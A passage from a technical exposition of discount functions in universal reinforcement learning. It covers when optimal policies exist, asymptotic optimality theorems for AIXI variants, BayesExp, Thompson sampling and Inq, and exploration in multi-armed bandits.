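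The threshold can also jump when the environment changes slightly. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0.5 at every step afterwards, while another gives 0 immediately and 0.5 + θ afterwards. If θ is positive, the second action is better when γ is above 1/(1 + θ), which is 0.99 for θ = 0.01 and 0.9999 for θ = 0.0001. If θ is zero, the first action is better for every γ. An agent that estimates θ from noisy rewards can never establish that it is exactly zero. Boone and Tuynman nevertheless construct an algorithm whose chance of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero. They also prove that a learner can certify its recommendation after a finite time only if a single policy satisfies the optimality equations for average reward. In this example with θ = 0, both actions lead to the best average.

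Outside finite processes, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist. Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem has a best stopping step for every γ, but that step rises from 31 at γ = 0.999 to about 1,000 at γ = 0.999999, so no policy is best for all γ near 1. As γ approaches 1, the best policy approaches never stopping, which earns nothing. This environment needs infinitely many states because the payment depends on the date.

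Finding a policy that is best for all γ just below 1 differs in an important way from setting γ to 1 in the definition of value. Ayoub and colleagues use this difference in training language models that earn a reward only for a correct final answer. With γ = 1, a correct answer has the same value after a long chain of reasoning as after a short one. With γ slightly below 1, the shorter chain is better. If γ is too low, a model may do better by giving quick answers that are more often wrong. Suppose one policy always succeeds and is rewarded after two steps with probability 0.9 and after three steps with probability 0.1, while another is rewarded after one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. The first policy is better only if γ is above about 0.908.

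*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which the limit loses a more serious distinction. A machine has an alarm that either never rings or rings once after an unknown delay. When the agent switches the machine on, it must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. Play mode keeps the display on, but it shows only random digits and colours that carry no information about the alarm. In both modes the agent can hear the alarm if it rings.

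The agent's reward is the information it gains, measured in bits. It initially assigns probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to the shortest delay, 1/8 to the next, and so on, for a total of two bits of uncertainty. An agent that inspects gains one bit immediately and expects one more from listening. An agent that plays expects to gain both bits by listening, since a long silence gradually convinces it that the alarm will never ring. Without discounting, both choices are worth two bits, but with γ = 0.99, inspecting is worth about 1.96 bits and playing about 1.91, because inspecting provides information earlier.

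Viteri and colleagues prove that inspection is better for every γ below 1, whereas the undiscounted total is the same for all policies. The policies are not equally informative, because an agent in play mode cannot rule out an alarm with a longer delay, however long it has heard nothing. A policy chosen by Blackwell's test would inspect, but one chosen by the limiting total might not.

### Environments with a limited supply of reward

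The total reward can also be finite because the environment limits it. In their work on measuring machine intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and then add up the rewards without discounting. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant because environments can encode much more complicated preferences about time than a list of weights can. For example, a task may lose its value after a deadline that depends on what the agent has done. They add that an explicit discount lets the designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

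The approach moves the discount into the environment. Take any discount with a total weight of 1 and any environment with rewards between 0 and 1. Multiplying each reward by its weight produces an environment that satisfies Legg and Hutter's condition, and an agent that adds up the new rewards behaves exactly like one that discounts the old ones. Whoever writes the rewards then has to choose the weights. Suppose an owner wants a robot to water a plant every day and considers every day equally important. The owner can't give the robot a reward of 1 each day, or any other constant positive reward. The rewards could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which is a geometric discount, or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …, which is the quadratic one. If the owner gave a reward of 1 on each of the first two days, those rewards would contradict every hypothesis in the robot's class.

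A universal agent without a discount function still has a time preference, which comes from how its prior beliefs weigh the admissible environments. Some of these environments pay 1 at a single step k and nothing at any other time. The shortest program for such an environment is longer than the shortest program for the number k by at most a constant number of bits, so AIXI's mixture gives it a weight of roughly 2^(−K(k)). Before the agent has any experience, these environments therefore contribute an expected reward at step k in proportion to 2^(−K(k)), which is the incomputable discount that Hutter proposed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

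Limiting the total reward does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Hutter's waiting example is admissible because its total reward is below 1 whatever the agent does, yet it has no best policy. Lattimore and Hutter allow undiscounted sums if, for each policy, the expected reward still to come tends to zero. The waiting example also meets this condition, since an agent that stops at step k gets nothing afterwards and an agent that never stops gets nothing. Their existence theorem needs a stronger condition, that the supremum over policies of the expected reward still to come tends to zero. In the waiting example, this supremum stays at 1 while the agent waits. Summable weights guarantee the stronger condition in every environment, because no policy can get more reward than the sum of the remaining weights.

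### Death as missing probability

If the agent might die, its expected total reward could be finite without a discount or a limit on the reward the environment gives. AIXI's mixture already seems to include this possibility. Some programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so Hutter's class has to include environments whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies at that step. They prove that no policy's value changes if the agent instead treats this probability as the chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

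A known, constant risk of death would act as a geometric discount, but AIXI's mixture also includes environments in which the agent never dies and receives a reward of 1 at every step. Each of these environments has a positive weight, so the expected undiscounted total is infinite at the start. Martin and colleagues keep the discount weights in their definition of value.

Experience doesn't remove the problem, because AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it lives. For every environment with a risk of death, the mixture contains a safe version that spreads the missing probability over the possible percepts. Each risky step the agent survives is evidence for the safe version, and the agent can never observe its own death, which would be evidence against it. If the true risk is 1% per step, the odds in favour of the safe version grow by a factor of 2.7 every 100 steps. Martin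 and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero whatever the true risk is. It may continue to believe that other actions are deadly, because it never tests the actions it avoids.

Treating missing probability as death also makes the agent's choices depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose an agent can either die immediately or live forever with a reward of 0.3 at every step. Living has a normalised value of 0.3 and death has a value of 0, so the agent chooses to live. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the value of living falls to −0.7 while the value of death stays at 0, so the agent chooses to die. When the probabilities add up to 1, the same shift lowers the value of every policy equally, so the agent's choice doesn't change.

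*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions whether missing probability has anything to do with death, since it may only mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions. Cole Wyeth, who wrote the paper with Hutter, repeats the doubt in a blog post, *AIXI with general utility functions*. The paper proposes treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, with the agent assuming the worst continuation. If rewards cannot be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the agent values every policy as it would under the death interpretation.

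If 0 is not a possible reward, the two interpretations can lead to different choices. In an example from the paper, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Under the death interpretation, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, so the risky policy has a value of 4/3. Both calculations use a discount, so neither interpretation replaces it.

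### Utilities over whole histories

The same paper also drops the requirement that an agent's goal be a sum of rewards. It assigns a utility to each history as a whole, including histories that end. A discounted sum of rewards is one such utility, but the designer could instead base utility on a particular pattern of observations or on the knowledge the agent acquires.

Continuity replaces summability as the required condition. A utility function is continuous if the first n steps of an infinite history determine its utility ever more closely as n grows. Discounted sums satisfy this condition, because two histories that agree for the first n steps differ in value by at most the remaining weight Γ_(n+1). With finitely many actions and percepts, continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

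The undiscounted waiting example violates continuity. Waiting forever has a utility of 0, but after any number of steps the agent could still stop and get nearly 1. The first n steps of waiting therefore don't determine the utility of the history, however large n is.

A continuous utility function doesn't need a weight for each time step, but it still imposes a horizon. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, then for every ε > 0 there is a step N after which nothing that happens can change the utility of any history by more than ε. The far future must therefore matter less and less, as it does under a summable discount. The choice of utility function determines how large N is for each ε.

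Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy but not necessary. Suppose the utility is 1 if a lamp stays lit forever and 0 if it ever goes out. This utility is not continuous, because a lamp that has stayed lit for any number of steps may still go out. Yet an optimal policy exists in every environment with finitely many actions and percepts. The probability that the lamp is still lit after n steps never rises as n grows, so a limiting argument like the one for discounted sums shows that an optimal policy exists. This agent has no time preference, since a failure at step 10 is as bad as one at step 10,000,000.

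If the goal is instead to make something happen, there may be no best policy. Suppose the utility is 1 if the lamp lights at least once, and the agent can press its switch only once. A press at step k lights the lamp with probability (k − 1)/k. Pressing later is always better, so no policy is best. An agent can therefore do without a time preference if its goal is to prevent something from ever happening, but an agent that wants to achieve something may need a reason not to postpone it.

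## Learning to act well in every computable environment

Summable weights guarantee that a best policy exists, but a universal agent still has to find it by exploring. The discount function affects whether the agent can succeed, because it determines how far ahead the agent needs to predict.

### Three standards of success

Suppose an agent with policy π has reached step t in an environment μ. Its gap at that step is the best normalised value that any policy could achieve from the same history, minus the value of π:

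gap_t = V*_μ(history before t) − V^π_μ(history before t)

The gap lies between 0 and 1. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its gap tends to zero in every one of them. There are three main versions of this standard:

- Strong: gap_t tends to zero with probability 1.
- Weak: the average of gap_1, …, gap_n tends to zero with probability 1 as n grows.
- In mean: the expected value of gap_t tends to zero.

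Since the gap never exceeds 1, the third version holds exactly when the probability of a gap above any fixed positive size tends to zero.

A geometric agent that blunders at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise acts perfectly, is weakly optimal because the fraction of steps on which it blunders tends to zero. It is not strongly optimal, because the blunders never stop, and it is not optimal in mean, because each blunder is certain to happen. If the agent instead blunders at each step t with an independent probability of 1/t, it is optimal in mean. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent blunders infinitely often and is still not strongly optimal.

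Strong optimality implies the other two versions, but neither of those implies the other. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions in 2011. For the weak version, they chose the most lenient standard of this form that still made sense to them, though they could have allowed far fewer serious errors.

### Optimal inside a trap

All three standards compare the agent with the best policy starting from the history the agent has reached. If the agent enters a trap where every reward is 0, the best policy from there also earns 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable when learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

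The standard even pushes agents towards traps, because an untested action might lead to something better. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than 1, so there may always be something better to find. They prove that a strongly optimal agent then eventually either brings about each possible event or loses the ability to. So with probability 1, the agent either gets destroyed or reaches a time after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot without such opportunities would have lost much of its normal power to act. As an alternative, they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the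 mentor in the long run.

Asymptotic optimality therefore measures whether an agent eventually learns to act well, not how well it does over its lifetime. It remains a useful test of a discount function, because an agent that fails it keeps missing rewards it could still get.

### Two impossibility results

Lattimore and Hutter first prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

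In an environment with two actions, where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, the best value is 1/2. If the agent goes down for long enough to use up a quarter of its remaining discount weight (29 steps for γ = 0.99), its value at the start of that run is at most 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the best value. A strongly optimal agent can therefore make only finitely many such runs, so it starts none after some step T.

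A second environment is identical, except that completing such a run after step T makes "down" give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never completes one, so it sees the same rewards as before and takes the same actions. Its value is at most 1/2, while a policy that went down and stayed there would have a value of about 3/4, so the gap never falls below about 1/4. This means, as Kim and Lee point out, that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee a long-run gap below any fixed number smaller than 1/4.

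The second environment is computable because a program can store T and calculate the length of the run. The agent's policy need not be computable, but it must be deterministic. If the agent randomises, the time of its last long run may vary from one life to another, and there may be no last long run.

The second result is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount. For any such policy, one can program an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always receives 0 when it could always have received 1, so its average gap is 1. Lattimore and Hutter do not think this rules out useful learning machines, because such an environment is roughly as complex as the agent, and the world is not usually set up to defeat an agent in this way.

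### Why the quadratic discount fails

The second result covers only computable policies. But for the quadratic discount γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), which Hutter had recommended for its growing horizon, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. The proof again uses a reward that becomes available only after long exploration.

1. In the first environment, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/4. The best value is 1/2. Suppose that some policy is weakly optimal.
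2. Suppose the agent goes down at every step from t to 2t. At a step s during this run, the rest of the run holds a fraction 1 − s/(2t+1) of the remaining weight. This is more than a quarter throughout the first half of the run, from t to 3t/2. Going down costs 1/4 per step, so the gap is more than 1/16 during that half.
3. The first half of the run makes up a quarter of the agent's first 2t steps. At step 2t, the average gap is therefore at least 1/64. If the agent made such runs infinitely often, the average would keep returning to at least 1/64 and could not tend to zero. There must be a step T after which the agent starts no more of them.
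4. The second environment is identical until step T. After that, going down at every step from some t to 2t unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down".
5. The agent never does this, so it can't tell the two environments apart. Its value in the second environment is at most 1/2.
6. A policy that goes down from t onwards gets 1/4 for about half of the remaining weight and 1 for the other half. Its value is about 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1 = 5/8.

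The agent's gap is therefore at least about 1/8 at every step after T, so its long-run average gap is also at least about 1/8. This contradicts the assumption that the policy is weakly optimal.

The agent has to explore for as long as it has already lived. At step 1,000,000, it must give up reward for a million steps to find out whether doing so unlocks a reward. If it finds none, it still can't rule out an environment in which the reward becomes available only later. The agent may miss a reward it cares about if it stops checking, but it spends too much of its life exploring if it continues.

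The argument doesn't depend on exactly how much reward the agent loses by exploring. If "down" gives a reward of 1/2 − c in the first environment, the bound on the average gap in step 3 is c/16 and the final gap is 1/4 − c/2. Both are positive for any c between 0 and 1/2, so the argument fails only if the agent loses no reward by exploring.

A geometric agent has no difficulty with these environments, but only because its discount makes it not worth pursuing the reward that the quadratic agent fails to find. With γ = 0.99, going down for t steps to unlock the reward is worthwhile only if 0.99^t > 1/3, which holds before age 110. From then on, always going up is the best policy by the agent's own weights, even though it earns 1/2 forever instead of 1. Each agent's gap depends on its own discount, so short-sighted agents face an easier test. The result shows that learning is harder for far-sighted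 agents, which does not imply that agents should be short-sighted.

### Bursts of exploration under geometric discounting

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The agent has a list of all these environments. It normally assumes that the first one on the list that fits its history is the true one, and follows the best policy for it. At each step k it also has a probability of 1/k of starting a burst of exploration that lasts log k steps, during which it chooses between its two actions by tossing a fair coin. (The method works for any finite number of actions.)

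New bursts keep occurring forever because the sum of 1/k is infinite, but the fraction of time the agent spends in them tends to zero. With natural logarithms, a burst at step 1,000,000 lasts about 14 steps. In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts on average and spends roughly a hundred steps exploring.

The agent moves down the list only when its current model makes a false prediction, and it can never move past the true environment. So it changes models only finitely many times, and the one it settles on may still be wrong about actions the agent has not tried.

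Suppose the best policy for this final model is not weakly optimal in the true environment. Then its gap exceeds some fixed size at a substantial fraction of steps, and with probability 1 infinitely many bursts start at such steps. A gap of that size means the model is wrong about something within the agent's effective horizon, so if the agent followed the truly best policy for the h steps of that horizon, it would see something that contradicts the model.

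In each burst that is long enough, the coin tosses match the best policy for h steps with probability about 2^(−h). Because the horizon h does not depend on the agent's age, this probability is the same for every such burst. Over infinitely many of them, the tosses match the best policy at least once with probability 1, and the agent refutes the model. This contradicts the assumption that the model was final, so the model's policy must be weakly optimal.

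The constant horizon also means that a burst noticeably lowers the agent's value only during the burst and in the h steps before it. These steps also take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's life, so the agent does almost as well on average as if it had never explored.

The theorem gives no useful bound on how long this takes. With γ = 0.99, 99% of the discount weight lies within 459 steps. Bursts do not reach that length until about step 10^199, and even then only about one in 10^138 would match a given policy throughout. The policy is also incomputable, because no program can always find the first environment on the list that fits the history.

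The positive theorem also depends on discounting. Lattimore and Hutter note that it would fail if the environment instead limited the total reward, as Legg and Hutter proposed, but that all the negative theorems would still hold.

### Where the line falls

The two theorems leave a wide range of discount functions undecided. Lattimore and Hutter expected the positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age. They expected the negative result to extend to computable discounts whose horizon is at least a fixed fraction of the agent's age at infinitely many steps. The subgeometric discount has a horizon that grows like √t, so neither conjecture covers it.

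Lattimore's 2013 thesis settled most of this, and Leike restates the results for the larger class of computable environments that may involve chance. No deterministic policy is weakly optimal if, for some ε, H_t(ε)/t does not tend to zero, where H_t(ε) is the horizon. This is the case for all power discounts, including the quadratic one, and for the near-harmonic discount. If the horizon never shrinks and H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε, an agent called BayesExp is weakly optimal. The subgeometric discount meets these conditions, so the positive result covers much more than the original conjecture.

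BayesExp is a modified version of AIXI. In 2010, Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, which disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI was weakly optimal. BayesExp normally acts as AIXI would, but it first calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring for a whole effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold ε_t, which slowly falls towards zero, it instead follows the most informative policy for H_t(ε_t) steps.

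The amount learned is the information gain, a standard measure of how far the agent's beliefs move. If the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, there is only a finite amount of information to gain. Each burst is expected to use up at least ε_t of it, so the number of bursts by step t is at most about a constant divided by ε_t. Each lasts no more than H_t(ε_t) steps, so the total time spent exploring is at most about

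constant × H_t(ε_t)/ε_t.

For BayesExp to be weakly optimal, H_t(ε_t)/ε_t must be a vanishing fraction of the agent's age t, which is the condition in Lattimore's theorem. Under the subgeometric discount with thresholds ε_t = 1/ln t, this fraction is about 7% at step 1,000,000 and about 0.02% at step 10^12. Under the quadratic discount, even the half-weight horizon equals the agent's age, so no choice of thresholds satisfies the condition.

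The horizon must therefore grow sublinearly with the agent's age. It can grow like the square root of age, or like age divided by its logarithm, but not in proportion to age, as it does under the quadratic discount, where that growth was the attraction.

### Rare explorations that never stop

A randomised agent can still learn under the quadratic discount if the standard is optimality in mean. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove this for Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon H_t(ε_t), and then picks again. As in BayesExp, ε_t falls towards zero. The theorem holds for every summable discount function and any countable class of environments that contains the true one, even if the environments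 involve chance.

Leike explains why the method works by sorting the possible environments into three groups:

- In the first group are environments whose best policy is also nearly best in the true environment. The agent loses little by picking one of them.
- In the second are environments that promise more than the true one can deliver. When the agent picks one, it tests the promise and finds that the rewards are lower than predicted.
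- In the third are environments that promise too little. The agent may not discover the error by following their policies, but when it picks from the first group it gets more than they predicted.

The true environment is in the first group and the probability of that environment does not fall to zero, so the agent keeps returning to that group. The other two groups lose their influence over time. This is only the intuition, and the proof for environments that involve chance uses a different argument.

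This result is consistent with the negative theorem for the quadratic discount, because a randomised agent can make long explorations less and less likely but still make infinitely many of them. Suppose an agent in the environments of that proof makes a choice at each of steps 2, 4, 8, …, 2^n, …. With probability 1/n, it goes down at every step until 2^(n+1), and otherwise it goes up. The probability that it is exploring is about 5% around step 1,000,000 and tends to zero, so its expected gap in the first environment also tends to zero. But the sum of 1/n is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many long runs. In the second environment, it would therefore eventually unlock the reward and could go down from then on.

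However, the average gap is again at least 1/64 at the end of every long run in the first environment, so the agent is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. A deterministic agent can't use this method, because its behaviour in a deterministic environment isn't random. Its expected gap is the same as its actual gap, so optimality in mean is the same as strong optimality.

Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal. For the quadratic discount, it is not if the class consists of the first environment and its unlocking variants, one for each value of T. When the first environment is the true one, the agent never rules out every variant. It eventually picks one of those remaining and goes down for a whole effective horizon, which from some point on is longer than its entire history. This happens infinitely often, so the average gap between the agent's value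 and the optimal value does not converge to zero.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal even with geometric discounting. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a better reward might lie at the end of a path, but the agent must give up a reward of 1/2 at each step to reach it. If there is no better reward, the agent should turn back after the first step. But it is still following the policy for the environment it sampled, so it takes the second step too. This lowers its value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9, and the agent repeats the mistake infinitely often.

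Thompson sampling tries only policies that would be best in some environment it considers possible, whereas BayesExp explores whatever is most informative. BayesExp therefore learns more about actions that no sensible policy would take.

### Strong optimality for agents that randomise

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that a randomised agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Their agent is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It requires a bounded horizon, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a number m such that

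Γ_(t+m)/Γ_t ≤ ε for every t.

Geometric discounting satisfies this condition. The subgeometric, power and near-harmonic discounts don't, because their horizons grow without limit.

Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length m, each chosen to maximize expected information gain. At any step, it can start a new expedition or take the next action of one it could have started earlier. The probability of each choice is proportional to the expedition's expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m+1)). Each length has m choices, one for each possible starting time, so the maxima across all lengths add up to 1. When Inq does not explore, it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs.

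Inq's initial weights for the environments fall slightly faster than AIXI's, so that it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Its probability of exploring therefore tends to zero. That probability depends on what remains to be learned rather than on the time step. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues explain why a fixed schedule is not enough. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something that is observable only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because its probabilities of exploring at those steps have a finite sum.

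Unlike Thompson sampling, Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, and at each step it will probably go back to the action it thinks best. This keeps its value from dropping each time it explores, but it also makes long expeditions very rare. The probability of completing a given ten-step expedition is below 1 in 10^30. However, that probability does not tend to zero while there is still something substantial to learn from the expedition, so Inq eventually completes it.

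The proof uses the bounded horizon to ignore everything beyond the next m steps, which changes the value by at most ε. For any fixed m, Inq's predictions for the next m steps become accurate, whatever actions it considers. This would not be enough if m had to grow with t. For example, an error of m/(m + t) in predicting m steps ahead at age t tends to zero for every fixed m, but stays at 1/2 if m equals t.

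Cohen and colleagues also compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simple grid worlds, where an agent has to find a cell that dispenses rewards. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid. The agents planned only six steps ahead with γ = 0.99, and those six steps carry about 6% of the total discount weight, so the results test the exploration methods but provide little evidence about the theorem.

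Perhaps no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, though this is only a suspicion. The unlocking environments cannot establish it, because an agent that may abandon any run can handle them even under the quadratic discount. Suppose the agent starts going down at step 2^n. At each step until 2^(n+1), it gives up with probability (ln n)/2^n, and after giving up it goes up until the next power of 2. It completes the run with probability about 1/n, so with probability 1 it completes infinitely many runs and finds any reward that such a run unlocks. Yet at any point during a run, the expected time until it gives up is at most about 2^n/ln n steps, which hold no more than a fraction 1/ln n of its remaining weight. Its gap in the first environment therefore tends to zero even during the runs. The unlocking environments are a very small family, however,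 and an agent that must learn every computable environment has far more to test.

Kim and Lee prove a slightly weaker result for AIQI, the model-free agent that predicts its own future rewards without modelling the environment. For any ε > 0, a designer can set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability 1, its gap is at most ε in the long run. The gap need not vanish, because AIQI keeps taking random actions with a small fixed probability. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires this probability to be at most 1 in 10,000 and AIQI to predict its rewards over 917 steps. The theorem also assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct description of its own future rewards, which depend on how it will act.

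The main theorem assumes geometric discounting, and an appendix extends it to any discount for which some λ below 1 satisfies

limsup γ_(t+1)/γ_t < λ.

In other words, from some step onwards, each weight must be less than λ times the one before. This condition is stricter than requiring a bounded horizon. The weights 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, … have a bounded horizon, since the remaining weight halves every two steps, but every second weight equals the one before. Inq's theorem therefore covers this discount, but AIQI's does not. Under the quadratic discount, the ratio of each weight to the one before is t/(t+2), which tends to 1, so neither theorem applies.

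The table shows which theorems cover which discounts.

| Discount | BayesExp (weak) | Thompson sampling (in mean) | Inq (strong) | AIQI (strong, to within ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, … | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subgeometric | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Quadratic and other power discounts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Near-harmonic | No | Yes | No | No |

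A "No" in the BayesExp column means there is a proof that no deterministic agent can be weakly optimal. A "No" in the last two columns means only that the theorem does not apply, so a randomised agent that meets the strong standard with a growing horizon may still exist.

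## Bandits, environments without traps, and regret

The theorems for all computable environments favour horizons that stay constant or grow slowly, because a far-sighted agent may have to spend much of its life exploring. In simpler environments, where a short trial can test any action and no mistake is permanent, a far-sighted agent loses little by exploring. In these environments, a constant horizon can keep an agent from learning something it could easily have found out.

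### A trial that never pays

A multi-armed bandit is an environment in which each reward depends only on the current action and chance. The name comes from slot machines, and the actions are called arms. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.8. The agent has never tried arm B, and believes there is a 2% chance that B always gives 1 and a 98% chance that it always gives 0. The agent would learn which is true by pulling B once.

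If the current step has weight 1, then for an agent with γ = 0.99 the current and future steps have a total weight of 100. If B is the better arm, switching to it gains 0.2 per step, or 20 in total, and a 2% chance of this gives an expected gain of 0.4. If B is worthless, the agent loses 0.8 once, and a 98% chance of this gives an expected loss of 0.784. The expected loss is larger, so the agent pulls A. It learns nothing about B by doing so, and its discount is the same at the next step, so it pulls A forever, even if B is better.

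Trying B now is better than never trying it if the quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t is above 0.784/0.004 = 196. For a geometric agent, this means γ must be above about 0.9949. Under the quadratic discount, the quasi-horizon is t + 1, so trying B is better from age 196 onwards.

The quadratic agent waits longer than that. A loss of 0.8 carries less weight at a later step, so postponing the trial reduces the discounted loss, but the agent also forgoes B's possible extra reward in the meantime. The two effects balance at age 390, when the agent tries B. The same calculation for the subgeometric discount gives an age of about 9,750. A geometric agent cannot gain by postponing, because its weights fall by the same proportion at every step.

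Gittins extended this kind of comparison to arms with random rewards in 1979. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the Gittins index of an arm as the average reward per pull up to the best time to stop, with both rewards and pulls discounted. Under geometric discounting, always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. Arm B has an index of 0.67 for γ = 0.99 and 0.95 for γ = 0.999, so only the agent with γ = 0.999 prefers it to A.

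Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, shows that when rewards follow a normal distribution, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the arm's mean reward as γ approaches 1. Roughly, an agent with γ = 0.99 judges each arm by a value that it is 99% sure the mean does not exceed. If its belief has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, that value is 0.73, and for γ = 0.999 it is 0.81.

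Geometric discounting is also convenient because an index rule can be optimal under it. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) notes that no index rule is optimal for an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting over a finite lifetime. The loss from using one may be small, however. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) reports that an index rule adapted to finite lifetimes behaves almost exactly like the optimal policy, at least for two arms and short lifetimes.

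### Giving up on a good arm

The agent in the first example starts out pessimistic about B, but an agent without that pessimism can also end up on the worse arm. Suppose the known arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0 at each pull. Its chance of giving 1 is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. Each failure then divides the odds that the arm is good by nine, and each success multiplies them by nine.

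Even if one more pull revealed for certain whether the arm is good, the agent would gain at most 0.4 per step, or 0.4/(1 − γ) in total, from a good arm and lose 0.4 on a bad one. The pull is therefore not worthwhile once the odds that the arm is good fall below 1 − γ. For every γ below 1, some finite run of failures makes the agent stop pulling the arm, and a good arm can produce such a run. The table gives the exact point at which the optimal agent stops.

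| γ | Excess of failures over successes at which the agent gives up | Chance that it abandons a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 3 | 0.14% |

Economists and statisticians call this incomplete learning. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces it to a 1974 result by Rothschild, which Banks and Sundaram and later Brezzi and Lai generalised. The paper attributes the effect to discounting, since Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting learns completely. Hutter cites textbooks by Berry and Fristedt and by Kumar and Varaiya for the general result that a Bayes-optimal agent can get stuck on a worse arm for any γ below 1. He adds that Berry and Fristedt analysed a wider family of discounts with bounded horizons, which have the same defect. The bounded horizon is therefore the cause, and the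 exact shape of the weights matters less.

A quadratic agent may also abandon a good arm for a while. But its horizon keeps growing while it pulls the known arm, and eventually trying the abandoned arm again is worth the expected short-term loss of reward.

Staying with a worse arm can still be sensible. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm gives a reward slightly below 1, while one of n other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0. If n is 1,000, the first arm gives 0.991 and γ is 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent never looks for the best arm, and its regret over 1,000 steps is 9. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average, for a regret of about 500. Its total reward is higher than the Bayes-optimal agent's only after about 55,000 steps, so whether the search is worthwhile depends on the agent's horizon.

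### When a Bayesian agent explores enough

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter asked when a Bayesian agent can do without an added exploration rule. He called a policy self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment in the class, which is essentially strong asymptotic optimality. He proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayesian agent for that class is too.

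The proof compares the agent with a rival policy, which may be a different one at each step.

1. The Bayesian agent maximises the average of its values over all environments, weighted by its current beliefs. The weighted average of its gaps is therefore no larger than the rival's.
2. Suppose the true environment has weight w in those beliefs. The agent's gap there is at most the rival's average gap divided by w. If w is 5% and the rival's average gap is 0.001, the agent's true gap is at most 0.02.
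3. If the rival's gap tends to zero in every environment, so does its average gap. With probability 1, the weight w does not tend to zero, so the agent's gap must.

Read loosely, the theorem contradicts the fact that, under geometric discounting, Cohen and colleagues' agent Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments while AIXI is not. Leike, who calls the theorem a source of great confusion, explains that the rival must do well starting from the histories that the Bayesian agent produces. If Inq took over from AIXI at step t, it might first have to explore everything that AIXI had neglected, so its gap at step t need not be small.

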